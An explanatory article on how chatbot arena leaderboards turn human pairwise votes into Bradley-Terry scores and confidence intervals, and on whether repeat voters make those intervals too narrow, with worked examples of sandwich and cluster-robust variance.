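# How far to trust chatbot leaderboard rankings built from human votes: Bradley-Terry uncertainty and repeated voters

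## How votes become scores and error bars

A chatbot arena is a public website that ranks AI systems, called models, by its visitors' votes. A visitor, or voter, types a question, two unnamed models answer it side by side, and the voter picks the better answer. The site uses many of these votes to calculate a score for each model, then ranks the models by score on a leaderboard.

The best-known arena started in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It was called Chatbot Arena, then LMArena, and became Arena in early 2026, by which time it was a company. Constantin reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) that its paid evaluation service for AI developers had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June 2026. *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) published the first leaderboard, which ranked nine models on about a week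 of votes. By November 22, 2026, Arena (2026) had counted 9,241,799 votes on 427 models for its text leaderboard alone.

Gemini 4 Carbon led that leaderboard with 1,527 points, 7 more than Gemini 4 Argon, and the models in fifth to tenth place were within 6 points of each other. Each score has a confidence interval, a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time if the method works. With gaps this small, whether the order means much depends on how wide those intervals are.

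### One vote, from prompt to reveal

The voter types a prompt of their own, and the site picks two models and shows their answers without names. The voter then chooses one answer, "tie" or "both are bad", as Chiang, Zheng and colleagues described in *Chatbot Arena* (2024). Anyone who can't decide can keep chatting with both models before voting. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026), it then draws new models for the next answer.

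Under the rules in Arena's *FAQ*, a vote doesn't count if it is cast after the models' names are revealed, and one person may vote as often as they like. Chiang and colleagues also used keywords to drop conversations that gave away a model's identity. Since May 2026, Arena has had a second source of votes, announced in its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). The site interrupts some ordinary one-on-one chats with a comparison between two randomly drawn models. In the trial that began in March, it interrupted 10% of these chats.

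LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the open-source package that computes the leaderboards, includes a minimal example that loads three columns from a file of about 140,000 votes: the first model, the second model and the winner. This basic calculation doesn't use the voter's identity or the prompt. Much of the dispute about the error bars is over whether leaving them out is harmless.

### The Bradley-Terry model

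The scores come from a formula called the Bradley-Terry model, where "model" means the formula and not a chatbot. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929 to rate chess players from tournament results, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry developed it again in 1952 for experiments in which people compare items two at a time.

Suppose every chatbot has a positive number for its strength. The chance that model i beats model j is i's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths, so a model three times as strong as its opponent wins three times in four. It is easier to work with the logarithm of the strength, which is the score s, because the formula then depends on a subtraction:

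P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + exp(-(s_i - s_j)))

If two models have equal scores, each has a 1/2 chance of beating the other. As the gap between their scores grows, the higher-scoring model's chance of winning approaches 1 but never reaches it, following an S-shaped curve called the logistic function.

The formula uses only the difference between two models' scores, s_i - s_j. Adding 5 to every score leaves every predicted chance unchanged, so no number of votes can settle the absolute level. Fang, Han and colleagues' survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) lists the usual remedies, which are to fix one model's score at zero or make all the scores sum to zero. An arena can also center its scores on a round number such as 1,000. A score of 1,527 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other scores from the same fit.

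Arenas usually report scores on the Elo scale, which is also used in chess. An Elo score is s multiplied by 400/ln 10, or about 173.7, plus a constant chosen by the site. This factor makes a 400-point gap equal to odds of 10 to 1, a 91% chance of winning. A 100-point gap means a 64% chance, and a 50-point gap means 57%. The 7-point gap between first and second place in November 2026 gives the leader a 51% chance of beating the runner-up.

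### Fitting the scores

To get from votes to scores, Arena uses maximum likelihood: it searches for the scores under which the votes that people actually cast were most probable. Write y = 1 if the first model won the vote and y = 0 if it lost, and let p be the chance that the formula gives it. The vote then adds

y ln p + (1 - y) ln(1 - p)

to the log-likelihood, and the fit picks the scores with the largest total over all votes.

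Fitting the Bradley-Terry model is ordinary logistic regression on a table with a row for every vote and a column for every model. In each row, the first model's column holds +1, the second model's column holds -1, and the rest hold 0. The fitted coefficients are the scores.

At the best fit, each model's actual number of wins equals the number the formula predicts, summed over all its votes. The prediction depends on the opponents' scores, so a model that wins 60% of its votes against strong opponents gets a higher score than one that wins 60% against weak ones. With only two models, the gap between their scores can be calculated directly. If A wins 60 of 100 votes against B, the fitted gap is ln(60/40) = 0.405, which is 70 points on the Elo scale.

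Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear on the leaderboard, and the site may show new and leading models more often than others. Arena reweights the votes to correct for this. In the version Chiang and colleagues describe, each vote is weighted by the inverse of the probability that the site would show that pair of models, so the scores approach what they would be if votes were spread evenly over all pairs.

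The Bradley-Terry formula doesn't cover ties, which make up more than a third of Chatbot Arena's data, so they need a scoring rule. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a post by the academic group that first ran the site, counts a tie as half a win and half a loss (y = 1/2). *CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026), a design for an arena of computer-using agents, treats a verdict of "both unacceptable" the same way, on the grounds that it expresses no preference.

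Counting a tie as half a win for each model keeps the arithmetic simple, but it also pulls their scores together. If a third of the votes between two models are ties and the better model wins two thirds of the rest, it gets credit for 61% of the votes, compared with 67% if ties are left out. The gap between the two models shrinks from 120 points to 79. The alternative is to give ties their own parameter. In Rao and Kupper's 1967 version, a model wins only if its advantage exceeds a threshold, and anything closer is a tie. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) extended this approach using Chatbot Arena's votes.

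The fit also breaks down unless a chain of wins and a chain of losses both lead from any model to any other, a condition that comes from the mathematician L. R. Ford. If a new model has won every vote so far, a higher score always makes its record more probable, so its estimate grows without limit. If two groups of models are never compared with each other, the votes don't determine the gap between their scores. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss, so a single tie links two models in both directions. For new arenas, Kovuru and Jannu add a small penalty on large scores, which keeps every estimate finite. With 1,000 or more votes per model, the problem should rarely come up.

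### The Elo update, and why Chatbot Arena dropped it

For its first seven months Chatbot Arena did not fit all the votes at once. It used Elo's own method, which changes two ratings after each result and then moves on:

R_i becomes R_i + K(y - p), and R_j becomes R_j - K(y - p)

Here K sets the size of the step. An expected win barely moves the ratings and an upset moves them a lot.

This update is gradient ascent on the same likelihood, one vote at a time. One vote's log-likelihood, y ln p + (1 - y) ln(1 - p), has derivative y - p with respect to s_i and -(y - p) with respect to s_j. A gradient step moves each score by a small multiple of its derivative, and on the Elo scale that multiple is K. Arena describes the Bradley-Terry fit as the batch form and Elo as the online form of the same problem.

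A chain of these updates gives later votes more weight. Suppose models A and B both start at 1,000 points, with K = 32. If A wins the first vote, A rises to 1,016 and B drops to 984. If B wins the second, the result is a slight upset, so each rating moves by 17.5 points and B finishes about 3 points ahead. If the two votes came in the opposite order, A would finish ahead by the same amount. The batch fit rates the models equally in both cases.

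Elo gives recent games more weight, which makes sense in chess because players improve and decline, but a chatbot whose files are fixed doesn't change. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (Zhu, 2024) cites a Chatbot Arena demonstration in which ratings shifted substantially when the same votes were processed in reverse order. LMSYS had also noticed this instability. The group tried to tune K to keep ratings stable while still letting new models rise quickly, then settled on running the update over 1,000 random reorderings of the votes. This made the scores more stable, but the intervals from the same reorderings were too wide.

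In December 2023, after collecting more than 130,000 votes, LMSYS switched to the Bradley-Terry fit. It explained that it had the full history of votes, so it did not need a method that works game by game, and that most of its models did not change. The order of the votes does not affect the scores under this fit. The new intervals were also wider for new models with few votes, as they should be.

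After the switch, it was still unclear which rating system is best. Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes how researchers fitted several systems to part of the votes from Chatbot Arena and a second dataset, then checked the rankings against win rates in the remaining votes. The Bradley-Terry fit could be accurate, but only when the models were compared equally often. Glicko, a relative of Elo that also tracks how uncertain each rating is, gave the most consistent results. Neither finding supports going back to plain online Elo.

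### The error bar for two models

How far off could a fitted score be? The simplest case has two models that meet only each other, n times, where the first wins each vote with true chance p. Its observed share of wins has a standard error, meaning the typical size of the chance error, of sqrt(p(1-p)/n). That is the usual formula for coin tosses. The score gap is the log-odds of the share, ln(p/(1-p)), and the slope of that function is 1/(p(1-p)). Multiply the standard error by the slope and most of it cancels:

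standard error of s_i - s_j = 1/sqrt(n p(1-p))

The product p(1-p) is at most 1/4, reached when the models are evenly matched, so the standard error is at least 2/sqrt(n). A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. Multiplying by 173.7 converts this to the Elo scale, where the half-width is at least 681/sqrt(n) points. Kovuru and Jannu do the same calculation and get about 68 points after 100 votes and about 22 after 1,000.

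Those intervals are wide for a leaderboard where single points separate neighboring models. In the example where A wins 60 of 100 votes, the fitted lead of 70 points has an interval from about 1 to 140. Two evenly matched models would need about 9,500 votes against each other to bring the half-width down to 7 points, the gap between first and second place in November 2026. A real arena can need fewer direct votes, because both models also face shared opponents and those votes help estimate the gap. The interval still shrinks only with the square root of the number of votes, so halving it takes roughly four times as many.

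A vote is less informative when one model usually beats the other. If a model wins with probability p, each vote provides p(1-p) units of statistical information. That is 0.09 at p = 0.9, about a third of the 0.25 for an evenly matched pair. Chiang and colleagues therefore concentrated votes on pairs of models with similar performance.

Ties, by contrast, make the standard error smaller. When a third of the votes between two equal models are ties and each counts as half a win, the outcomes vary less than coin tosses do, and the standard error is about 18% smaller than the formula 681/sqrt(n) gives. The sandwich standard errors that Chiang and colleagues chose for the leaderboard account for this because they use the observed variation in the votes instead of deriving it from the formula. So 681/sqrt(n) is a lower bound for votes without ties and a rough guide otherwise.

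In LMArena's sample output, Gemini 2.5 Pro has a rating of 1124.07 and a variance of 10.85. The square root of the variance is 3.29, and 1.96 times that is 6.46. Subtracting 6.46 from the rating and adding it gives the printed bounds of 1117.61 and 1130.53. Grok 4, with a variance of 57.84, has an interval more than twice as wide. LMArena also uses the intervals to calculate a rank spread, the best and worst places a model could hold.

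### What the error bar takes for granted

The two-model formula rests on four assumptions, and the simplest intervals for a full leaderboard inherit them:

- Votes are independent of one another. Repeat voters break this, since one person's tastes run through all of that person's votes, and so do prompts that many people submit.
- Each model has one fixed score. A company that changes a hosted model without notice breaks this.
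- All votes come from one population of voters. This fails if groups of voters want different things from a chatbot and the mix of groups shifts.
- The chance of winning depends only on the difference between two scores. Rock-paper-scissors preferences break this, where A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A.

Because the Bradley-Terry model assumes that win chances depend only on score differences, it can describe all 90,951 possible pairs among 427 models with 426 free numbers. This lets an arena rank two models that have rarely been compared directly. But as Fang and colleagues point out, it also means that no set of scores can reproduce a cycle, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A.

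Smaller departures from the Bradley-Terry assumptions are easier to correct. In votes from one-on-one chats, Arena found that voters favored the answer on the left, and that a model had an advantage if its maker had also made the model used earlier in the conversation. Arena added a term for each effect to the fit, a correction that works only for biases someone has already noticed.

It can be hard to tell which assumption has failed. When LMSYS first scored two versions of GPT-4 separately in 2023, the March version got 1201 points and the June version 1152, which implies a 57% chance that the March version would win a matchup between them. People may have preferred the older version, but the site had replaced it in late June, and LMSYS considered two other explanations. The voters or their prompts might have changed around July, or the comparison might be unfair because the older version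 had never faced the models that arrived later. The interval around each score can't help choose among these explanations because it covers only random variation within an unchanging process. LMSYS put the older version back online to face its successor directly, and after 1,000 new votes the older version's performance still held up. That counts against the two rival explanations, though 1,000 votes spread over many opponents can't measure a 49-point gap very precisely.

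Independence is the assumption that people most easily misread. Independent votes on the same model can still agree often, because a strong model wins most of them. If a model beats some opponent 80% of the time, two independent votes on that pair will agree 68% of the time. The score already accounts for this agreement, so it doesn't make the error bar less accurate.

The formula requires votes to be independent given the scores. A vote's residual is its outcome (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) minus the win probability from the fit. If the fit gives a model an 80% chance of winning, the residual is +0.2 after a win and -0.8 after a loss. Residuals average out to zero, and under the independence assumption, one vote's residual doesn't help predict any other's.

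Now suppose a voter who strongly dislikes the model's long-winded style casts 20 votes on the same pair. The model loses 14 of them, though the fit predicted 4 losses. The residuals lean the same way because the same dislike influences all 20 votes. These votes provide less information about voters in general than 20 votes from 20 strangers would, but the formula treats both sets as 20 independent votes.

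More votes probably do make Arena's leaderboard more reliable, as the site tells visitors, but one person's hundredth vote can add much less than the formula implies. The difference depends on how many votes come from the same people and how strongly those people's residuals lean in one direction. By January 2024, Chiang and colleagues had collected 243,329 votes from 90,051 users, or 2.7 per person. That average doesn't rule out a small group voting hundreds of times each while most people voted once.

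## The case for the published intervals

Arena can defend its error bars even if the Bradley-Terry formula isn't true. In their 2024 paper on the method, Chiang and colleagues at LMSYS define a model's score as the value the fit would approach as the number of votes grew without limit. The interval then only has to describe how far the current fit is likely to be from that value.

### A score that exists even if the formula is wrong

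Suppose the site could collect unlimited votes from the same mix of voters, prompts and pairings. The target scores are the ones that would predict those votes best:

s* = the scores s that minimize E[-y ln p - (1 - y) ln(1 - p)]

E is the average over all those votes, and the expression in brackets is the negative log-likelihood of one vote, so s* is the maximum likelihood fit to infinitely many votes. The definition doesn't require p to equal the real win rate of any pair. It also covers ties, because the expression is still defined when y = 1/2.

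Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes, B beats model C in 60%, and A beats C in 60%. No Bradley-Terry scores can produce all three rates, because the first two imply that A beats C 69% of the time. If the site shows the three pairs equally often, the target scores put A 47 points above B and B 47 points above C. These scores predict a 57% win rate for A over B and for B over C, and 63% for A over C. Each prediction is off by about three percentage points, but each model's total number of wins is correct, and so is the order. If C beat A 60% of the time instead, all three target scores would be equal.

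The statistician David Freedman, whose 2006 article Chiang and colleagues cite for the technical conditions, had doubts about using robust standard errors when a formula may be wrong. If the formula is badly wrong, he argued, a robust standard error may correctly describe the scatter of the estimates, but the estimates probably mean little, except perhaps as descriptive statistics. That exception covers Arena's leaderboard, which summarizes how each model did against the field. The three-model example suggests that mild failures of the formula do little harm to this summary.

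Researchers are still studying how much the summary leaves out. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) gives precise conditions for when the Bradley-Terry formula suits a set of comparisons. Chiang and colleagues also worked out a score that doesn't use the formula. For each chain of pairings that leads to a model, it adds up the log-odds of the observed win rates, then it averages these sums over all the chains. The result equals the Bradley-Terry score when the formula is right, and it is still well defined when preferences are circular, as when voters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. But it needs a win rate for every pair, which a site with hundreds of models can't get.

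### The sandwich formula

With the target fixed, the next job is to estimate how far the fitted scores scatter around it. Start with a single vote t, and write x_t for its row of +1, -1 and zeros in the regression table. (One model's score stays at zero, so its column drops out.) The vote pulls on the scores in proportion to its residual:

u_t = (y_t - p_t) x_t

A surprising win pulls the winner's score up and the loser's down by the same amount. At the fitted scores, these pulls cancel across all votes, so the u_t sum to zero.

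The second ingredient is H, a matrix that measures how quickly the total pull changes as the scores move:

H = sum of p_t(1 - p_t) x_t x_t'

The prime turns a column of numbers into a row, so x_t x_t' is a square table with a row and a column for each model. If H is large, a small change in the scores is enough to cancel a given pull, so the votes pin the scores down tightly. Near the target, the error in the fitted scores is approximately

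fitted s - s* = H^-1 (sum of u_t)

with the pulls now calculated at the target scores, where they cancel on average but not in any one sample. The variance of the fitted scores is therefore H^-1, times the variance of the total pull, times H^-1. If the votes are independent, the variance of the total is the sum of the variances of the single pulls, and u_t u_t' estimates each of those. This gives

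variance of fitted s = H^-1 (sum of u_t u_t') H^-1

Statisticians call this variance formula the sandwich because H^-1 appears on both sides of a middle matrix. When the Bradley-Terry formula is right and every vote is a win or a loss, the middle matrix equals H on average, so it cancels one H^-1 and the variance is H^-1. For two models, that is the familiar 1/(n p(1-p)).

If A wins 60 of 100 votes against B, the residuals are 0.4 for each win and -0.6 for each loss, and their squares add up to 24. H is 100 × 0.6 × 0.4, which is also 24. The variance is therefore 24/24², or 1/24, and the 95% interval extends 70 Elo points to either side, the same as under the simple formula. If A instead has 40 wins, 20 losses and 40 ties, its share is still 60% and H is still 24, but the squared residuals add up to only 14, so the interval extends only 53 points to either side.

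The theory behind this dates to 1967, when Peter Huber proved that a maximum likelihood estimate based on a wrong formula still approaches a target value as data accumulate, and that with enough data its errors follow a bell curve with the sandwich variance. In 1982 Halbert White showed how to estimate that variance from the data. He also identified the target as the version of the formula closest to the truth, meaning the one that loses the least information. Chiang and colleagues rely on both results.

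Both Huber and White assumed independent observations, though. The variance of a sum also contains a product u_s u_t' for every two different votes s and t, and the plain sandwich omits these products because they average to zero if the votes are independent. They don't average to zero if one voter's residuals lean the same way, so cluster-robust standard errors add back the products for votes by the same voter. The plain sandwich is therefore robust to a wrong formula for the win probabilities, but not to repeat voters.

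### Which pairs the site shows, and how much each vote counts

When the formula is wrong, the target also depends on how often the site shows each pair. Suppose 80% of the votes in the three-model example compare A with B, and the other two pairs get 10% each. A's target lead over B grows from 47 points to 66, although no voter has changed their mind. The fit now matches the A-B win rate more closely because most of the votes compare those two models.

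Chiang and colleagues' inverse-probability weights prevent this. A pair with probability P supplies a share P of the votes, and each vote has weight 1/P, so every pair has the same total weight. In the example, this restores A's lead over B to 47 points.

Reweighting the votes makes the estimate noisier. Out of 1,000 votes, the 800 on the common pair each get a weight of 1.25 and the 200 on the two rare pairs each get a weight of 10, so those 200 carry two thirds of the total weight. A standard rule of thumb divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of their squares, which makes the 1,000 votes equivalent to about 420 equally weighted ones. The sandwich estimator accounts for the added noise because it multiplies each vote's pull on the estimate by that vote's weight. When Arena introduced an improved reweighting scheme in July 2025, it reported wider intervals and warned visitors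 to expect more ties in the ranking. This counts in Arena's favor, because the change made its leaderboard look less decisive.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the site's current policy, says that reweighting keeps the scores unbiased whatever sampling probabilities the site sets. This is roughly right for the mix of pairs, given plenty of votes. But reweighting can't make up for missing votes between pairs that were never compared. A model that the site retired in 2024 has no votes against a model released in 2026, so the estimated gap between them comes entirely from shared opponents and the Bradley-Terry formula. Reweighting by pair also doesn't change the mix of voters and prompts.

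Unequal pairing can be deliberate. Under the adaptive rule in the 2024 paper, the chance of showing pair a is proportional to

sqrt(V_a/n_a) - sqrt(V_a/(n_a + 1))

where n_a is the number of votes on the pair so far and V_a is the estimated variance of a single observation. This is the amount by which one more vote would shrink the standard error of the pair's win rate. If two pairs have the same variance, one with 100 votes is about 31 times as likely to come up as one with 1,000.

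Chiang and colleagues fitted scores to 213,576 real votes, then simulated new votes from those scores to compare random and adaptive pairing. Estimating the win rates to a precision of 0.2 took 6,800 votes with random pairing and 4,400 with adaptive pairing. For the scores, the reduction was much smaller, from 17,200 votes to 16,400 at a precision of 0.3, or 52 Elo points. The Bradley-Terry fit already shares information among pairs, so choosing pairs adaptively helps less. According to its current policy, Arena typically samples public models uniformly, with adjustments.

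Adaptive pairing creates its own dependence between votes, because earlier votes influence which models the next voter sees. Chiang and colleagues handled this for the win rates with a central limit theorem that allows such feedback as long as every pair keeps some minimum chance of appearing and those chances settle down over time. The theorem covers the site's choice of pairs, but it doesn't help if the same voter brings the same tastes to vote after vote.

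### How the intervals did in tests

The bootstrap is an alternative to the sandwich method. It repeatedly draws a new set of votes at random from the real ones, with repeats allowed, and refits the scores. The spread of the refitted scores gives the interval. Chiang and colleagues tried both methods and found the results nearly identical. They chose the sandwich intervals because these were more stable, though wider, in small samples and slightly narrower in large ones.

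The site itself switched later. According to Arena's changelog, it bootstrapped the leaderboard intervals until July 2025, then changed to a closed-form calculation from the same large-sample theory to save computing time. Clayton's *How I Sped Up the ChatBot Arena Ratings Calculations* describes cutting an earlier version of the whole computation from 19 minutes to 8 seconds. Arena compared the old and new intervals and found that they agreed closely. This is good evidence that the algebra and the code are right, but no evidence that the votes are independent, because the sandwich and a bootstrap that redraws single votes both treat votes from the same voter as independent.

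A more direct test checks coverage, meaning how often the intervals contain the true score. Nobody knows the true scores of real models, so Chiang and colleagues simulated each model's score from a U-shaped beta distribution, which puts most models near the top or the bottom of the range. They generated votes from those scores, calculated the intervals, and repeated this 20 times for 4 to 20 models and up to 100,000 votes. Coverage stayed close to its intended level whatever the number of models, and other settings gave similar results.

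Twenty trials give only a rough check on any one model's 95% interval, which should miss about once but could easily miss twice or not at all. Averaging over models makes the check more reliable, and the result matches the theory, so there is little reason to doubt it.

The bigger limitation is that the simulation did not model individual voters. It drew each vote independently, so it could not have detected harm from repeat voters. It also generated the votes from the Bradley-Terry formula, so it didn't test the main advantage of the sandwich intervals, which is that they remain valid when the formula is wrong. The simulation does show that the large-sample approximation works at realistic numbers of votes when all the assumptions hold.

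In the second test, Chiang and colleagues replayed 213,576 real votes. They computed intervals from growing samples, and these always contained the scores from the full set. But these were the wider intervals that they adjust to cover all the models at once, and they warn that coverage is less meaningful here than in the simulation. The full set is also not independent of the samples. If a few hundred heavy voters had pushed up a model's score, they would have done so in both, and the replay would still have shown perfect coverage.

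So the case for independence has to come from how the site collects its votes.

### Keeping the votes honest and separate

Random, anonymous pairing supports the published intervals more than any formula does, because it spreads each voter's tastes over many models. In January 2024, the average voter cast 2.7 votes and so saw five or six answers from a field of about 50 models, which means most people rarely judged the same model twice. Even someone who cast 100 votes would have seen each model only about four times if the site had drawn them evenly. A preference that affects one vote per model adds very little correlation to any one score, which is probably the best argument for treating the votes as independent.

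The argument is weaker for people who vote often, so limits on voting also matter. By late 2024 the site capped daily votes per internet address and screened for bots with Cloudflare and Google's reCAPTCHA v3, according to Zhao, Rush and Goyal's *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*. It also thinned out the most repeated prompts. Huang, Nasr and colleagues worked with the site's developers on further defenses, including a login, and found that these substantially raised the cost of an attack, as they report in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*.

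Zhao and colleagues were more skeptical of the filters, which they thought did more to stop bots than to tell careful votes from careless ones. In October 2024 they got past the bot checks with a program that sent 100 queries and voted "tie". A daily cap also doesn't limit how much one person contributes over a year.

The 2024 paper also proposed a statistical test for anomalous voters. For each vote by the person under test, it looks up all the earlier votes on the same pair and calculates

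p = (1 + number of earlier outcomes at least as high as this one)/(1 + number of earlier votes)

An outcome is 1 if the second model won and 0 if the first did. Suppose the second model won 10 of 99 earlier votes. A new vote for it gets p = 11/100 = 0.11, which is mildly surprising. One such vote means nothing, so the test combines them by a method of the statistician Ronald Fisher:

M = -2 × (sum of ln p)

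If the person votes like the crowd, M should rarely exceed a threshold from the chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom per vote. Twenty votes, each with p = 0.11, give M = 88, well over the threshold of about 60. The test checks M at five random points within the first 100 votes, so that voters can't time their behavior around the checks. Each check is stricter than a single check would be, because running five raises the chance of a false alarm.

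As printed, the formula detects unusual votes in only one direction. A vote for the first model always gets p = 1, however badly that model usually does, and adds nothing to M. The test can therefore miss about half of a contrarian's unusual votes.

Chiang and colleagues tried the test on 25 voters they had hand-picked as anomalous, for example because they had typed "hi" 100 times, and on 25 normal voters with at least 50 votes each. At an overall false-alarm level of 10%, the test caught 13 of the 25 anomalous voters and wrongly flagged 1 normal one. At 30%, it caught 21 and wrongly flagged 8. The paper reports a true positive rate of about 90%, but that figure fits the share of flagged voters who were anomalous at the 10% level (13 of 14), rather than the share of anomalous voters the test caught (13 of 25).

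The normal voters are more informative about the intervals. The test checks whether a person's votes look like random draws from the crowd's, which is close to checking whether that person has a consistent bias. At the 30% level, it flagged 8 of the 25 normal voters, about as many as chance alone would produce. That is a little encouraging for the platform, but 25 people is a tiny sample, and a sincere voter with a moderate, steady preference for short answers could easily pass a test designed to catch people typing nonsense.

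Arena added a filter for statistically anomalous voters to its leaderboard data in September 2025. In January 2026 it began applying its vote filters more consistently and reported minimal changes in the rankings, though it said larger changes were possible where there were few votes. If the order of the large leaderboards had depended on bad votes, this cleanup should have changed it more.

### Do the votes track quality?

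Even independent votes would be useless if people clicked at random, so Chiang and colleagues checked 160 votes against expert judgments. In each vote, GPT-4-Turbo had faced the weaker Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo. Graduate students at Berkeley judged the same answers with the model names hidden, spending three to five minutes on each and looking up the facts. Arena's voters agreed with these experts 73% to 83% of the time. The experts agreed with each other 90% of the time on the Llama comparisons and 79% on the GPT-3.5-Turbo comparisons.

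The paper treats this agreement as validation, but two people will often agree by chance when one model usually wins. In the Llama comparisons, the voters preferred GPT-4-Turbo 81% of the time and the first expert preferred it 89% of the time. Two people choosing at random with those leanings would agree on about 75% of the votes, ignoring ties. The voters and the first expert agreed on 73%. The second expert agreed with the voters more often than expected by chance for both opponents, and clearly so for GPT-3.5-Turbo, at 83% compared with an expected 71%.

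The average preference is better evidence, since the score depends on it. Voters and experts all favored GPT-4-Turbo in both comparisons, but they differed on how much stronger it was. The voters' 81% win rate for it over Llama-2-13B implies a lead of about 254 Elo points, whereas the experts' 87% and 89% imply about 330 and 370. Careless votes pull win rates toward 50% and bring the scores closer together, which usually leaves the order unchanged. No confidence interval would reveal this effect, because the score being estimated is defined by the votes people cast, including mistaken ones. This evidence also comes only from lopsided pairs. At the top of the leaderboard, where the models are nearly even, a small bias shared among voters could decide the order.

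### Arena-Rank

The method now runs on Arena-Rank, a package LMArena released to replace its old, unmaintained code. Arena-Rank combines the reweighting with the closed-form intervals, which, along with other improvements, make it more than 30 times as fast as the old code.

Voters may prefer an answer because it is longer or has more headings and bullet points, so the package can also control for this by adding columns to the regression for differences in style. The chance that one model beats another then depends on the gap between their scores plus a term for each style difference, and the regression estimates the scores and style effects together. A model's score becomes an estimate of how it would do against answers in a similar style. Arena still defines the target as the best fit to the whole distribution of votes, and the sandwich estimator still applies, with a few more columns.

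Adding style terms changes what the leaderboard measures, and the interval doesn't cover that choice. In August 2025, Arena noticed that style affected votes on search-based answers differently from votes on ordinary chat, so it went back to the plain Bradley-Terry fit as the default for its search leaderboard while it studied the difference. Each version estimates a legitimate set of scores, and a model can rank differently in the two.

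The package makes no comparable provision for repeat voters. LMArena's documentation for version 0.1.1 describes no option for grouping votes by voter. The package includes a notebook that analyzes voter patterns in PRISM, a research dataset that links ratings to the people who gave them, so its developers have clearly thought about differences between voters. But the documented intervals still treat every vote as an independent draw. Changing that would require a column in the data identifying each voter and a different middle term in the sandwich variance estimator.

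## The case for grouping votes by voter

Voters differ in their taste for short answers, a chatty tone, many headings, replies in their own dialect, and the house style of one company's models. Because of these differences, ten votes from one person contain less information than ten votes from ten people. A taste that everyone shares doesn't distort the confidence intervals, because the scores already reflect it.

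An exaggerated example shows how much less information repeated votes from one person provide than votes from different people. Suppose models A and B are equally popular overall, but half of all voters pick A 80% of the time and the other half pick it 20% of the time. With one vote from each of ten strangers, A's share typically misses the true 50% by about 16 percentage points. With ten votes from one person, it typically misses by about 33 points, because the share tends to land near 80% or 20%. Even a thousand votes from that person provide less information about A's overall popularity than three votes from strangers, because they only reflect one person's taste.

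### Adding before squaring

The plain sandwich estimator doesn't account for this loss, because it squares each vote's residual separately and then adds the squares. Shuffling the voters' names among the votes would not change the result.

The remedy is to treat all the votes by one person as a cluster, a group of votes that may be correlated, and to assume only that different people vote independently. Cameron and Miller (2015), in *A Practitioner’s Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference*, trace the method to work by Halbert White in 1984 and by Kung-Yee Liang and Scott Zeger in 1986. It changes the middle of the sandwich:

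plain variance = H^-1 (sum over votes of u_t u_t') H^-1

cluster-robust variance = G/(G - 1) × H^-1 (sum over voters of U_g U_g') H^-1

G is the number of voters, and U_g is the sum of the pulls u_t from all the votes by voter g. So the calculation adds up each voter's pulls before squaring the total.

Suppose four voters each compare A and B five times, and A wins 12 of the 20 votes. The Bradley-Terry fit gives A a 60% chance of winning, so each vote for A has a residual of +0.4 and each vote for B has one of -0.6.

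| Voter | Votes for A | Votes for B | Residuals squared, then added | Residuals added, then squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 0.8 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 1.6 | 4 |
| All | 12 | 8 | 4.8 | 10 |

H is 20 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 4.8. The plain variance is 4.8/4.8², so the standard error of A's lead is 79 Elo points. The cluster-robust variance is (4/3) × 10/4.8², which gives a standard error of 132 points, 5/3 times the plain one. A's fitted lead is 70 points either way, because clustering changes only the interval.

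Voter 1 accounts for much of the difference. Five residuals of +0.4 contribute 0.8 if each is squared separately, but 4 if they are added before squaring. Voter 3 has the opposite effect. With two votes for A and three for B, the residuals partly cancel, and the contribution drops from 1.4 to 1. Clustering would narrow the interval if every voter were this evenly split, but in practice clustering usually widens the interval, according to Cameron and Miller.

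The residuals are a little too small because the model was fitted to the same voters. The factor G/(G - 1) corrects for this, but Cameron and Miller note that it usually reduces the bias without removing it.

They also give a rule of thumb for the design effect, which is the true variance divided by the variance if all votes were independent. For two models and equally active voters, it comes to

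design effect = 1 + r(m - 1)

where m is the number of votes per voter and r is the intra-voter correlation, which measures how strongly one voter's residuals lean the same way. On a full leaderboard, the votes that matter most for a model's score are the ones each voter cast on that model. This is why random pairing helps.

Even a weak correlation matters if the clusters are large. Cameron and Miller cite economist Brent Moulton's study of earnings, which covered 18,946 people in 49 states and found a correlation of only 0.032 within states. With an average of 387 people per state, the design effect for a factor that varied only between states was 13.3, so the correct standard errors were 3.7 times the usual ones.

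The design effect is larger when some voters cast many more votes than others. With 100 votes from ten voters and a correlation of 0.05, it is 1.45 if each voter casts ten votes, but 5.1 if one voter casts 91 and the other nine cast one each. The average is ten votes per voter in both cases, so an arena's average number of votes per person is a poor guide to how much clustering matters there.

### Redrawing voters instead of votes

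The bootstrap can also account for clustering if it resamples voters instead of single votes. Each round draws G voters at random, with repeats allowed, from the G voters in the data. It then refits the scores, counting a voter's votes once for each time that voter was drawn. Cameron and Miller consider 400 rounds more than enough in most settings. The variance estimate is the variance of the refitted scores across rounds, multiplied by G/(G - 1) to match the formula.

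In the four-voter example, the bootstrap standard error for A's share of the votes is 16 percentage points, or 18 after the correction. With the usual slope, this again converts to 132 points on the Elo scale. The jackknife, a related method that leaves out one voter at a time and refits, gives 136 points.

But a bootstrap on a real leaderboard would refit the score itself, and this example is too small for that. One resample in 256 consists of four copies of voter 1, who always chose A, so A's fitted lead in that resample is infinite.

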